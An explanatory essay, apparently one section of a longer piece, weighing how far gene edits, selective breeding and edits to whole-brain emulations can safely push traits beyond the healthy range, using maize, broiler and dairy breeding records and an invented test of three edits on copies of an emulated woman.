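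In the model, every edited embryo gets two copies of the protective version of a gene, and two copies have exactly twice the effect of one. This assumption is hard to check for the rarer protective versions. If 2 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population are protective, only one person in 2,500 has two of them. A study of 500,000 people would include about 200, which is too few to rule out a moderate harm. The assumption fails badly for the sickle-cell variant, since one copy protects against malaria but two cause sickle-cell disease.

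Current tools cannot make dozens of precise changes to an embryo at once, and Visscher and colleagues think that ability may be about 30 years away. They present their results as benchmarks for an ethical debate and recommend starting with fatal childhood diseases caused by single genes. They also suggest that changing a few variants may prove safer than changing many.

An editor might not need natural variants at all. Doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's blood-forming cells to make more fetal haemoglobin, a form of the oxygen-carrying protein that the body mostly stops making after birth. The edit targets a gene that controls fetal haemoglobin, and it has a much larger effect than the common natural variant of that gene. British and American regulators have approved the treatment. The patient's children do not inherit the edit, but it shows that a tested change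 can be useful even when its effect is larger than the common variant's.

### Epistasis

Epistasis means that the effect of one variant depends on which other variants a person has. For two variants, one can write

trait = μ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + γx₁x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of copies, β₁ and β₂ are their separate effects and μ is the level in someone with neither. The last term is the interaction. If γ is zero, the effects add up and an editor can predict the result of both changes from studies of each. If γ is not zero, the prediction is wrong by γx₁x₂. Ten edits form 45 pairs and forty edits form 780, and variants can also interact in larger groups or with the thousands that the editor leaves alone.

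One copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria, and so does alpha-thalassaemia, another inherited change to haemoglobin. In 2005 Thomas Williams and colleagues reported that Kenyan children who had inherited both were hardly protected at all. Both conditions are common in that region, and an editor who added their separate benefits would have expected these children to be the best protected in the population.

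Other interactions between genes limit a variant's effect to certain people. Variants of a gene called ERAP1 affect the risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, mainly in people who also have an immune-system variant called HLA-B27. For everyone else, editing ERAP1 to prevent the disease would probably make little difference.

Large studies nevertheless suggest that most inherited variation in human traits is additive. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits. Identical twins share all their variants and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so additive effects alone should make identical twins twice as similar as fraternal twins. The results fitted that pattern for 69 per cent of the traits. In 2021 Valentin Hivert and colleagues examined 70 traits in about 255,000 unrelated people from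 UK Biobank. The additive effects of common variants accounted for 21 per cent of the variation on average. Interactions between pairs of variants accounted for an estimated 5.5 per cent, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The team concluded that a precise answer would require many millions of people. Visscher and colleagues cite association studies and selection experiments in laboratory species as evidence that the effect of an edit may not depend much on a person's other genes.

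But twin studies cannot settle the matter. In 2012 Or Zuk and colleagues showed that some models with strong interactions produce twin data that look additive. Family members also share their surroundings, which makes small interactions hard to isolate.

More important for an editor, a rare interaction adds very little to the variation in a population, however severe it is. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have two copies of one protective variant, 1 per cent have two copies of another, and one person in 10,000 has both pairs. If having both pairs shifts some trait 5 SD in a harmful direction, the interaction contributes 5² × 0.0001 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent, of the variation. Hivert and colleagues could not have detected it in their totals, yet every embryo that received both edits would suffer the full effect.

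Evidence that traits are mostly additive therefore applies well to existing people, and to modest edits that keep a person within the range they span. The evidence becomes weaker as editors combine more variants that rarely occur in the same person. The combinations with the largest predicted benefits are often ones in which nobody could have observed an interaction.

### Applying the rule to emulations

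An engineer could adapt the 2017 criterion by setting a faulty parameter to a value that many healthy people have. The strongest reason to do so would be the same as for genes, that a common value has already worked in many different brains. That evidence would be weaker if the engineer changed several parameters at once, as it is when ten gene variants are changed together.

The comparison is inexact because a gene variant is a distinct sequence that a person either has or lacks, while most brain parameters vary continuously. The most common version of a gene exists in real people, but a typical channel density might be an average, and an average can fail, as it did in the model neurons. There is also no database like UK Biobank for the channel densities or connection strengths of living people, so an engineer usually couldn't find out whether a value was common, let alone whether the people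 who had it were well.

The record of healthy carriers is less useful for emulations because carriers develop with the variant from the start. In people born with two copies of delta-32, for example, the immune system formed without working CCR5. An adult emulation would be changed after its other parts had adjusted to the old value.

In other respects, the emulation's engineer would be much better placed than an embryo editor. Wits University explains that researchers cannot confirm that an edit has reached every relevant cell of an embryo, because examining them all would destroy it. An engineer could read every parameter of an emulation without harming it, so would at least know what the edit had changed. Ranisch, Trettenbach and Arnason (2022), in *Initial heritable genome editing*, describe a further dilemma for embryo editors, who cannot justify the first births until they have shown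 that editing is safe enough, but cannot fully show this without those births. Neither the child nor any descendants who inherit the change can consent to the experiment.

An emulated adult could agree to an edit beforehand, and engineers could restore a saved copy if it went wrong. The change would not pass to children through sperm or eggs, although every later copy of the edited emulation would have it. The embryo rules are strict partly because a mistake would last a lifetime and could spread to descendants. If engineers kept the original and did not release further copies of the edited emulation, they would have less reason to forbid every uncommon value in advance and more opportunity to find out what such values do.

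## Breeding and selection far beyond the original range

For more than a century, plant and animal breeders have pushed traits beyond the range found in their starting populations. Their results are the best evidence about the second half of the range rule, which treats every change outside the healthy range as unvalidated. Breeders have recorded how far the intended trait moved and, less thoroughly, what else changed. However, they change inherited traits over many generations, whereas an engineer would edit a finished brain.

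### Oil and protein in Illinois maize

In 1896 Cyril Hopkins of the University of Illinois began to select maize for the chemical content of its kernels. He started four strains from one variety, one each for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. Each year he and his successors analysed ears from each strain, usually 60 or 120, and planted seed from the best fifth. By 2005 the high-oil strain had gone through 106 generations of selection and the high-protein strain 105 (Dudley 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

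The founding variety had 47 grams of oil and 109 grams of protein per kilogram of kernel. After about 100 generations, the high-oil strain had 224 grams of oil and the high-protein strain had 269 grams of protein. Other accounts differ somewhat. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*, for example, reports 20 per cent oil and 32 per cent protein.

Dudley's figures can also be converted to SD. By generation 61, the high-oil and low-oil strains differed by 140.6 grams, which was 34 times the SD among the founders' ears, so one founder SD was about 4.1 grams. The high-oil strain at generation 100 was therefore about 43 SD above the founders. The same calculation puts the high-protein strain about 15 SD above them. By generation 61, the strains' averages were already beyond those of any unselected maize.

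The low strains stopped changing after generation 76. The low-oil strain had almost no oil left to lose, since zero is only 11 SD below the founders' average. The low-protein strain stopped at about 5 per cent protein. Hill suggests in *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals* that this is near the minimum for a seed that can grow.

Other parts of the kernel changed too. Between generations 67 and 99 of the high-protein strain, protein rose by 41 grams per kilogram while starch fell by 93. Extra protein must displace something, but starch fell by more than twice as much as protein rose. Protein also rose in both oil strains, although breeders were selecting one for more oil and the other for less, so opposite selection did not have opposite side effects on protein.

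### Why the strains could go so far

A population can move far beyond its founders without new genes if many genes affect the trait and their effects roughly add up. Suppose 100 genes affect oil content equally, each plant has two copies of each gene, and 20 per cent of all copies are a version that raises oil content. The average plant has 40 oil-raising copies out of a possible 200. The standard deviation (SD) is √(200 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 5.7, so a plant with all 200 would be 28 SD above average. The chance that a single random mating would produce such a plant is about 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. Selection makes the oil-raising versions slightly more common in each generation, until plants that would almost never have occurred in the original population become common.

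This example leaves out the effects of weather and soil, which would increase the SD, but it resembles what researchers have found in the maize. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the oil strains and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Dudley estimates that the versions that raise oil made up only about a fifth of the copies in the founders, so they had plenty of room to become more common.

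Existing variation may not explain all of the progress, since Dudley describes it as much greater than anyone could have predicted. Hill thinks new mutations supplied much of the later variation. In one experiment, researchers selected for high and low body weight in mice so inbred that they had almost no genetic differences. After 50 generations, the two lines differed by about 20 per cent of the average weight, and new mutations must have caused nearly all of that difference. Some genes may also have begun to matter only after selection had changed the genes they interact with.

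Because of such interactions, a breeder who estimated each gene's effect once and relied on that estimate for a hundred generations would fail. Interactions between rare variants barely show in a population, but selection can make those variants common. The maize data in *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* do not settle whether the rarity of the variants is why most traits look additive. The Illinois breeders avoided the problem because they never had to predict a plant a hundred generations ahead. They measured new ears every year and chose parents from those, so any interaction that had begun to matter was already affecting the measurements.

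### How well anyone predicted the results

Selection kept working for a century, but forecasts of its speed were mostly wrong. In *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, Leng (1961) checked 12 forecasts that earlier researchers had made by extending past trends, and at least nine had failed. For example, after ten generations one researcher expected all four strains to level off soon, but three kept changing.

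Leng also tested the standard formula for the response to selection:

R = i h² σ

Here R is the expected change per generation, σ is the SD of the trait and h² is its heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. The selection intensity, i, is how many SDs above average the chosen parents are, which is 1.4 when breeders keep the best fifth. Strictly, the formula applies only to the next generation, but breeders often assume it will hold for five or ten. Leng used it to make 24 forecasts, each for ten generations. Fourteen were too high, five were too low and five were reasonably accurate.

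One of the failed forecasts concerned the high-protein strain, which had made no progress between generations 38 and 50. Researchers therefore expected none in the next ten generations, but its protein content rose by 3.3 percentage points. According to Dudley's history, the breeders began to add nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53 and the rate of progress nearly doubled, which may explain the rise. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, so the strain may already have had genes for more protein than the soil allowed it to produce.

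Leng got a much better result by considering the germ's size and its oil content separately. The germ, the part of the kernel that grows into a new plant, holds most of the oil. From measurements up to generation 40, he calculated that the high-oil strain should reach 14.9 per cent oil by generation 60. The actual figure was 14.8, while the standard formula gave 17.2. Leng made this calculation after the results were in, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast. Still, it suggests that an engineer who understood what produces a high IQ could predict the effect of an edit better than one who only knew which parameters correlate with IQ.

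### Chickens four times as heavy

Broilers, which are chickens raised for meat, have changed almost as much as the maize. In a study published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised three strains together on the same feed. Two came from flocks left unselected since 1957 and 1978, and the third was a commercial strain from 2005. At 56 days old, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams. If the standard deviation (SD) within the 1957 strain was about 12 per cent of its average weight, the 2005 average would be roughly 30 SD above the 1957 average.

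Hill describes an earlier experiment that separates the effects of breeding and food. Gerald Havenstein and colleagues raised the 1957 strain and a 2001 commercial strain, each on copies of the 1957 and 2001 diets. The table gives the average weight of males at 42 days.

| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 591 g | 641 g |
| 2001 | 2,271 g | 2,903 g |

Hill attributes about 80 per cent of the improvement to genes, but the effects of genes and diet do not simply add. The modern diet added only 50 grams to the old strain, and modern genes added 1,680 grams on the old diet. Testing each change separately would therefore have suggested a weight of 591 + 50 + 1,680, or 2,321 grams, with both together. The actual birds were 582 grams heavier. The extra weight was good for farmers, but it shows that even when selection among birds is additive, the result may not be additive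 if something else changes as well.

The birds grew disproportionately. Breast meat rose from 11 per cent of the bird in the 1957 strain to 21 per cent in the 2001 strain. This differs from the equal enlargement that Hanson thought a brain would tolerate. Organs that had supported a small, slow-growing bird had to support a much larger one.

### Damage to legs, hearts and fertility

Many broilers cannot walk properly. In 2008 Toby Knowles and colleagues reported on 51,000 British birds with an average age of 40 days. About 28 per cent walked poorly, and 3 per cent could hardly walk. A fast-growing bird can also need more oxygen than its heart and lungs can supply. The right side of the heart then enlarges and fails, and fluid collects in the abdomen, a condition called ascites. In a worldwide survey in 1996, nearly 5 per cent of broilers were affected.

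Death rates changed less than these problems might suggest. In the experiment with the 2001 strain, 3.6 per cent of modern birds died within 42 days and 6.8 per cent within 56 days, compared with 2.1 and 4.0 per cent of the 1957 strain. Modern birds were less likely to have died by the time they reached any given weight, because they reached it much sooner. So whether selection made the birds less healthy depends partly on whether one compares them at the same age or the same weight.

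The main drawback of breeding dairy cattle for milk yield was lower fertility. The average yield of American Holstein cows doubled in almost 50 years, from about 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms of milk a year, and Hill attributes about half of the increase to genes. Meanwhile, fertility fell by roughly 1 per cent a year, which is hard to notice from one year to the next but adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years. Cows also became thinner, and a cow that is losing weight in early lactation may not become fertile until she starts to regain it.

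In 1998 Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of such side effects in broilers, pigs and dairy cattle. They attributed the effects mainly to limited resources, since an animal that uses more for growth or milk has less left for health and reproduction. An emulation needs no food, so it might avoid some of these trade-offs. But its brain regions still share connections and chemical signals, so an edit that increased demand on one of these could leave less capacity for other uses.

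The side effects are not inevitable. In a similar experiment with turkeys, birds of a 2003 strain reached 11 kilograms in half the time a 1966 strain took, and were no more likely to die. Breeders have also reversed some of the damage by selecting against it. The breeding company Aviagen compared its 2005 broiler lines with unselected flocks descended from their 1972 ancestors. The modern birds were more than twice as heavy at 42 days, yet 75 per cent had good leg health, compared with 68 per cent of the unselected birds. Hill cites other industry data in which leg health worsened until breeders began selecting for it. These figures come from companies that sell the birds, but they show that fast growth and sound legs can improve together.

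Dairy breeders, too, began to select for fertility and health as well as milk, and in 2016 Adriana García-Ruiz and colleagues reported that fertility, lifespan and udder health were improving rapidly in American Holsteins. The breed had the genetic variation needed to correct the problem all along, but breeders had to measure fertility before they could select for it.

### Small steps and discarded failures

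The high-oil maize finished 43 SD from its founders but moved only about 0.4 founder SD per generation on average. Breeders chose parents from existing plants, so each year's choice was within the range of that year's crop. They were in effect recomputing the range after every step, but each new generation was also tested, because seeds that could not grow left no descendants and the breeders discarded four ears in five.

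Selective breeding is good at removing changes that kill or sterilise. If a combination of genes was fatal, the breeders lost a few plants and continued the strain from the others. If an engineer moved one emulation 43 SD in a single edit and the edit failed, the engineer would have no survivors to continue from and would not know which part of the change caused the failure.

Small steps protect only against problems that somebody measures or that stop the animal from breeding, so slow damage can still build up. Dairy fertility declined for decades because each year's cows could still have calves, even if they needed more attempts. Damage can also affect animals that were never going to breed, such as a broiler that goes lame shortly before slaughter.

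Relaxing selection sometimes reveals hidden harm. Hill describes an experiment in which the experimenter selected fruit flies for more abdominal bristles for 80 generations. When the selection stopped, the number of bristles dropped sharply, because some of the genes that increased it made the flies less fit. The flies had seemed to tolerate the change only because the experimenter kept choosing the parents.

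### Hsu's case for much higher intelligence

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that people could raise human intelligence as far as breeders have raised oil content. He assumes that about 10,000 variants affect cognitive ability and that their effects mostly add up. He estimates that the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps 6 SD above average, and claims that existing variants could produce someone as far beyond von Neumann as he was beyond an ordinary person.

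In a short calculation, Hsu estimates the available range as about √N SD, where N is the number of variants. With 10,000 variants that gives 100 SD, but the calculation leaves out how common each variant is. In a more detailed example, he supposes that 10 per cent of the versions at each of the 10,000 places are harmful. An average person then has about 1,000 harmful versions, and a person 3 SD above average has about 900. One SD is about 33 versions, so someone with no harmful versions would be about 30 SD above average. Hsu's estimate of 10,000 variants is very rough, because the signal in his data was weaker than the noise. But even with a tenth as many variants, someone with no harmful versions would be about 10 SD above average, which is higher than anyone has ever been.

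The maize and broilers support Hsu's claim that a population can go far beyond its founders by recombining existing genetic variants. But racehorses suggest that some inherited traits may not respond this way. Breeders have selected thoroughbreds for speed for more than two centuries, but winning times in the Kentucky Derby have hardly changed since about 1950. Greyhound times show a similar pattern. Yet researchers have estimated the heritability of thoroughbred performance at almost 50 per cent, and calculated from this that the horses should have been improving substantially.

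Hill offers several possible reasons, but none fully convinces him. Perhaps no available mutation makes a horse faster. The estimate of heritability may be too high, because the foals of champions get the best trainers. The same error could affect estimates for intelligence, since clever parents often give their children a better education as well as their genes. Intelligence may also be more like speed than like oil content, because it depends on many parts of the body working well together, and evolution probably favoured it for a long time. But a cow's milk yield also depends on many organs, and it doubled. The breeding record therefore makes Hsu's claim plausible but doesn't show how far intelligence could be increased.

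### Benson-Tilsen's limit of 7 SD

Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this reasoning but would stop at about 7 SD. In *Downside risks of genomic selection*, he warns about traits outside the "regime of adaptedness", the conditions in which the body's systems work together. For example, someone who can lift a certain weight cannot lift four times as much by burning four times the calories. A small change has a small effect within the regime, but the whole system may fail outside it.

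Benson-Tilsen's example is Robert Wadlow, who was 272 centimetres tall, about 15 SD above the average man. Wadlow had circulation problems and died at 22. A hormonal disorder caused his height and may have directly caused some of his illness, so he is an imperfect example of what ordinary height variants would do. But the argument does not depend on the cause of his height. The heart can supply a body a few centimetres taller, so any 50 height variants might be harmless together. A thousand could still be fatal together, even though no study of small groups of variants would find a harmful interaction between them.

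He lists ways the same thing could happen to a very intelligent brain. Several would not affect an emulation, such as a head too large for birth or too little blood reaching the tissue. But an emulation's corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the brain, might run out of capacity, or groups of neurons that normally compete within limits might begin to obstruct one another.

Selecting by polygenic score adds another danger. Such a score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of many variants, and current scores for IQ explain about an eighth of the variation between people. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cautiously estimates that raising such a score by 10 SD would raise IQ by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. At that rate, raising IQ by 7 SD would require raising the score by 21 SD. A better score would need a smaller increase, but with current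 scores the person's genes would have to be much more unusual than their intelligence. Benson-Tilsen notes that pushing a score that far may stop it from measuring the trait and may increase something harmful instead.

The broilers' failing hearts and legs are good evidence for his warning. But their legs later improved, which suggests that the regime of adaptedness can move if other traits change along with the first. That improvement took breeders many generations, whereas Benson-Tilsen hopes to reach 7 SD in a single generation of children, so 7 SD is not obviously a cautious limit. At the maize's pace of 0.4 SD per generation, reaching it would take about 17 generations, or more than 400 years if each lasted 25 years.

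Editing adults would probably achieve less. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* puts the most optimistic gain from editing genes in adult brains at 2 or 3 SD, partly because adults are past the childhood periods when some kinds of learning are easiest. An edit to an adult emulation could have the same problem, even if the engineer could change every cell at once.

### Too few people to predict character

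A further objection, from research on AI alignment, is that too few people have very high intelligence to show how it would affect character. Researchers can measure only people who exist, and the number of people falls quickly with each standard deviation above the mean.

| Distance above average | People alive, out of 8 billion | People expected in a study of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 SD | about 11 million | 675 |
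| 4 SD | about 250,000 | 16 |
| 5 SD | about 2,300 | 0.14 |
| 6 SD | about 8 | 0.0005 |
| 7 SD | 0.01 | close to 0 |

Suppose psychopathy affects 1 per cent of people in general but 10 per cent of those at 4 SD. A study of 16 people at 4 SD would have about an 18 per cent chance of including no psychopaths, so even a tenfold increase could go unnoticed. Two other parts of the objection are that researchers would have to wait about 20 years to see how each group of enhanced children turned out, and that character probably depends on finer details of the brain than a test score does.

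The maize breeders of 1896 also had no data about plants 43 SD above average. They succeeded because each generation gave them data on plants slightly further from the original average. Thin data are therefore a strong objection to a single leap but a weaker one to a slow series of steps, as long as someone measures the right thing at each step. The breeders could measure oil content with a chemical test. There is no comparably simple test for kindness or honesty, and more intelligent people are likely to be better at giving the answers a tester wants.

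Breeders have seldom measured anything like motives, but they have sometimes changed them by accident. Selecting chickens by weight, for example, also changed how much they wanted food. Selection for growth gave broilers such large appetites that farmers have to ration the birds they keep for breeding, which would otherwise become too heavy to reproduce well. Hill reports that researchers who selected chickens for low body weight produced some birds that barely ate.

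An experiment with laying hens shows how a test of productivity can miss a harmful change in behaviour. A hen can lay more eggs than her neighbours by bullying them, so choosing the best individual layers may favour aggression. William Muir instead selected whole families kept in shared cages, by how well each group survived and laid. He reported in 1996 that annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 9 per cent in the fourth. The early figure was high partly because he had not trimmed the hens' beaks. Still, he could correct the behaviour quickly once he measured its effects on the group.

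Maize oil, chicken growth and milk yield all went far beyond their original ranges, usually in the direction breeders intended. The edge of the range was therefore a poor guide to what was possible for a directly measured trait. The range rule's label of "unvalidated" still fits the organism's other traits, since breeders learned about lameness, infertility and aggression by producing animals that had them. An engineer who raised an emulation's intelligence could likewise get the expected test scores and still not know whether its temperament had changed.

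## Testing a new combination on copies of an emulation

An engineer could check an edit for side effects on a copy before applying it to the person who wanted it. If no human has ever had a particular combination of values, running a copy with that combination is also the only way to observe its effects directly.

### An invented test of three changes

Nobody has carried out such a test, so this example is invented. Ruth is an emulated woman who wants a better memory and more drive, and her engineer proposes three changes. Change A strengthens the connections in her prefrontal cortex that hold information in mind. Change B slightly raises dopamine signalling in her ventral striatum. Change C makes some of her neurons recover faster after firing. Each new value occurs in healthy people, and the combination passes the box and distance tests, but no one on record has all three.

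The engineer saves Ruth's state and starts every copy from it. Three changes, each on or off, make eight (2³) versions. The engineer tests the single changes, then the pairs, then all three together, and can return to the saved state if a version fails. Unmodified copies live in the same virtual surroundings as the edited ones. Without this comparison, the engineer might blame an edit for harm caused by boredom or isolation.

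Suppose the copies take a test of recklessness, and these are the average scores:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20 |
| A | 22 |
| B | 23 |
| C | 20 |
| A and B | 25 |
| A and C | 22 |
| B and C | 23 |
| A, B and C | 40 |

Change A adds 2 points, B adds 3 and C adds nothing. Each pair scores exactly what these single effects predict, so the engineer would expect 25 from all three together. The actual score is 40. The excess is a three-way interaction:

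interaction = y_ABC − y_AB − y_AC − y_BC + y_A + y_B + y_C − y₀

Here y is the average score of the named version, and y₀ is the score of the unmodified copies. The result is 15, which an engineer who stopped after testing the pairs would have missed.

Testing every combination is practical with three changes but not with twenty. Twenty optional changes form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations in all. Doing 300 one-year runs of each combination would take about 315 million years of experience. A thousand copies running at a thousand times normal speed would need about 315 years to finish.

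Ruth will end up with only one of those combinations, so her engineer could test that one first and try smaller sets only to find the cause of a failure. A company that let each customer choose from the twenty changes could not take this shortcut, but it could borrow a method from software testing. Eight combinations can be chosen so that every pair of changes appears in all four on-and-off states. Those eight tests would expose many harmful pairs, but they could miss an interaction among three changes, like the one in the example.

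### What 300 runs without a failure would show

Surgeons face a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula, often called the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper 95 per cent limit on the complication rate is about 3/n, provided that n is more than 30. The formula comes from the chance of seeing no failures when the true rate is p:

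(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If the long-run failure rate is more than 1 per cent, the chance of 300 successful runs in a row is less than 5 per cent.

The runs must be independent, which is harder to arrange with software than with patients. A program that starts from the same state, with the same inputs and the same random numbers, does the same thing every time, so 300 identical runs provide no more evidence than one. Suppose the engineer instead puts copies through ten situations 30 times each, and the situation alone determines whether a copy fails. If all 300 runs succeed, they count as only ten independent successes, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent. They also provide little evidence about how a copy would respond to a situation that was not among the ten, such as a bereavement.

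The length of each run matters too. If each run lasts a month, a 1 per cent chance of failure per run would add up to a 70 per cent chance over ten years. To lower the limit to 1 per cent over ten years, the engineer would need about 36,000 months of failure-free running, even if the risk never rose with time.

All these copies are copies of Ruth, so they are a sample of one for judging whether the edit would suit other people. With n = 1, the same equation gives an upper limit of 95 per cent. The crab circuits that looked alike until heat exposed their differences are a good reason to take this limitation seriously.

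An upper limit can mislead an engineer who uses it as a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such limits may backfire in later calculations, and recommend combining the data with prior knowledge. Suppose the engineer first treats every failure rate as equally likely. After 300 successes, the average estimate is 1/302, or 0.33 per cent. For twenty separate edits with the same record, adding up the estimates gives a total risk of about 7 per cent. Adding up the upper limits gives 20 per cent, which might lead the engineer to reject a worthwhile plan.

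The starting assumption hardly affects an estimate based on 300 runs, but it nearly determines an estimate based on one person. After one success, an engineer who began with no opinion would estimate a failure rate of 33 per cent among other people, while an engineer whose earlier experience was equivalent to one failure in ten people would estimate 9 per cent.

### Checking the model as well as the edit

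A strange result might come from a fault in the emulation rather than from the edit. To look for such faults, modellers use verification, which checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation, which checks that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) applies these ideas to emulated people.

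One of their examples is the length of the time steps in which a computer advances a simulated brain. If the steps are too long, neurons fire together in a way that real ones would not. Ruth's engineer could rerun the reckless version with steps half as long, which would take roughly twice as much computation. If the recklessness disappeared, the software's arithmetic would be the likely cause.

Linssen and Koene propose validating an emulation by comparing it with the original person on a large set of tests. Some would measure activity in the network, such as how often neurons fire and how closely they synchronise. Others would measure memory, planning, language, social understanding and recall of personal events. The emulation should resemble the person rather than score highly, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. By the same standard, Ruth's edited copies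 should do better on memory and score about the same as before on nearly everything else.

Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could itself change a person's needs and goals. The engineer should therefore compare the edited copies' scores with those of unmodified copies, not with Ruth's scores from before the scan.

Validating the unmodified emulation does not validate the edited one. Linssen and Koene point out that a model's predictions are not guaranteed to be useful outside the context it was built for, and no living woman has Ruth's three changes to serve as a comparison. Her builders could partly address this by giving Ruth a dopamine-raising drug before the scan and giving the emulation a simulated dose afterwards. If both responded in the same way, the builders could trust tests of change B more, but not tests of the other two changes or the combination.

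This gap matters most to people studying biological brains. Ruth will go on living as software, so her copies' behavior is direct evidence about her own future, even if a biological brain would react differently.

### How well anyone can measure character

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient, and the tests for character are among the weaker ones. Personality questionnaires are fairly consistent. In 2014 Timo Gnambs combined studies in which people took the same questionnaire twice within a short time, and the correlation between their scores averaged about 0.8. Shalom Schwartz's questionnaires measure how much people value things such as power, tradition or the welfare of others, but their scales are often less consistent, partly because each uses only a few questions. The Defining Issues Test scores how people reason about moral dilemmas,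 but they may not act the way they reason.

All of these rely on what people say about themselves. Linssen and Koene note that people may exaggerate or fake their answers, and that test designers can include questions to catch inconsistencies. A copy with a better memory could more easily keep a false story consistent.

Outside judges avoid this problem, but they can be biased towards whoever hires them. For the Psychopathy Checklist, a trained assessor interviews a person and studies their records. Two assessors in a research project usually agree closely, with a reliability of around 0.9. In 2008 Daniel Murrie and colleagues looked at American trials in which opposing sides had each hired an expert to score the same man. Reliability was only 0.39, and the experts' scores tended to favour the side that was paying them. Judges of an emulation should therefore not work for the company that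 wants to sell the edit, and they should not know which copies have it.

Testing behaviour directly takes many situations. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. Honesty in one test had a correlation of only about 0.2 with honesty in another, so a single test said little about a child. Combining tests helps. If k tests have an average correlation r with one another, the reliability of their total is

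k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If the average correlation between tests is 0.23, nine tests give a reliability of 0.73 and thirty give 0.90. An engineer could use a fresh copy of Ruth for each test, so that no copy would grow suspicious from earlier ones. But even thirty tests of petty cheating might not predict how she would behave if she gained power over other people.

Copies would also make small average changes easier to detect. On a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, an individual's score has to change by about 1.2 SD before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The engineer could detect a change of about 0.12 SD by comparing the averages of 100 edited and 100 unmodified copies, which is more precise than any psychologist can be with a living person. But averaging removes only random error. If the questionnaire contains the wrong questions, or if the edit makes every copy better at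 faking, the error will be the same in all of them.

### Delayed madness, slow drift and lost tolerance

In 2009, Yudkowsky doubted that testing on copies would be enough. He warned that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear after a person branched off a copy. Dopamine drugs are a reason to believe him, since the compulsions they can cause can take up to ten years to appear.

Researchers could run the copies for longer. At a thousand times normal speed, simulating ten years would take less than four days. But the 2024 simulation with as many neurons as a human brain ran at 1/120th of normal speed. At that speed, simulating ten years would take 1,200 years. A fast copy also could not converse with ordinary people, so it would have to spend those years with simulated characters or other emulations.

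Ten years of such a life might harm anyone, so the edited copies must be compared with unmodified ones. If 2 per cent of the unmodified copies and 6 per cent of the edited copies broke down, a test with 300 of each would show about 6 cases against 18, which is unlikely to be chance. With 50 of each, it would show about 1 against 3, which could easily be chance. Judges who knew Ruth might notice early signs, such as unusual suspicion, before the copy did. A ten-year test would not reveal a breakdown that began in the eleventh year.

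Yudkowsky also thought that people might not notice if their goals shifted only a little at a time. If Ruth's concern for others fell by 0.05 SD a month, no monthly check-up would find a difference from the month before, yet after five years it would have fallen by 3 SD. The engineer should compare her with the saved state every time. Judges who saw her every week could get used to the change, so it would be better to have judges watch recordings made years apart, in random order. The engineer could also start a copy of Ruth from the saved state and ask what she thought of the later Ruth.

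Unmodified copies would help separate the effects of the edit from those of ordinary ageing and experience, because their goals would drift too. But the comparison would not show which changes were bad. Ruth might care less about her career after five years because the edit had damaged her motivation, or because she had thought about it and changed her mind. Even the original Ruth might be a poor judge of which had happened.

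His last worry was that a brain might use up its tolerance for change. Suppose Ruth's brain can absorb 10 units of disturbance, and each edit uses up 1.5. After six edits she seems perfectly well but has only 1 unit left. A seventh edit would exceed what her brain can absorb, and a week without sleep might too.

Longer runs would reveal a loss of tolerance only if something stressful happened during them, and outside judges would see nothing wrong until then. The engineer could measure the remaining tolerance by disturbing the copies more and more until they failed. If unmodified copies withstood random changes of 10 per cent to their channels and the edited copies withstood only 4 per cent, the edit would have reduced Ruth's tolerance. The result would apply only to the kinds of disturbance tried, and the engineer would have to drive copies of Ruth to breakdown on purpose to get it.

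### The people in the tests

Running each of the eight versions 300 times would create 2,400 copies of Ruth. If an emulation can have experiences, a failed run is a person who has become ill, frightened or cruel because of an experiment. Returning to the saved state would end that copy, not cure her, and start another who had never had the problem.

Sandberg set out the issue in his 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations*. *Can software suffer?* (2014) lists some of his questions, including what happens if someone ends one version of a person and leaves others running. Since nobody can yet prove whether software suffers, he recommends assuming that an emulation has the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, he argues that if doctors may not let a human patient die, nobody may switch off an emulation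 with the same condition. Researchers could end up caring for large numbers of emulated "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure. In a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also raises the possibility that some would have lives not worth living and be unable to say so.

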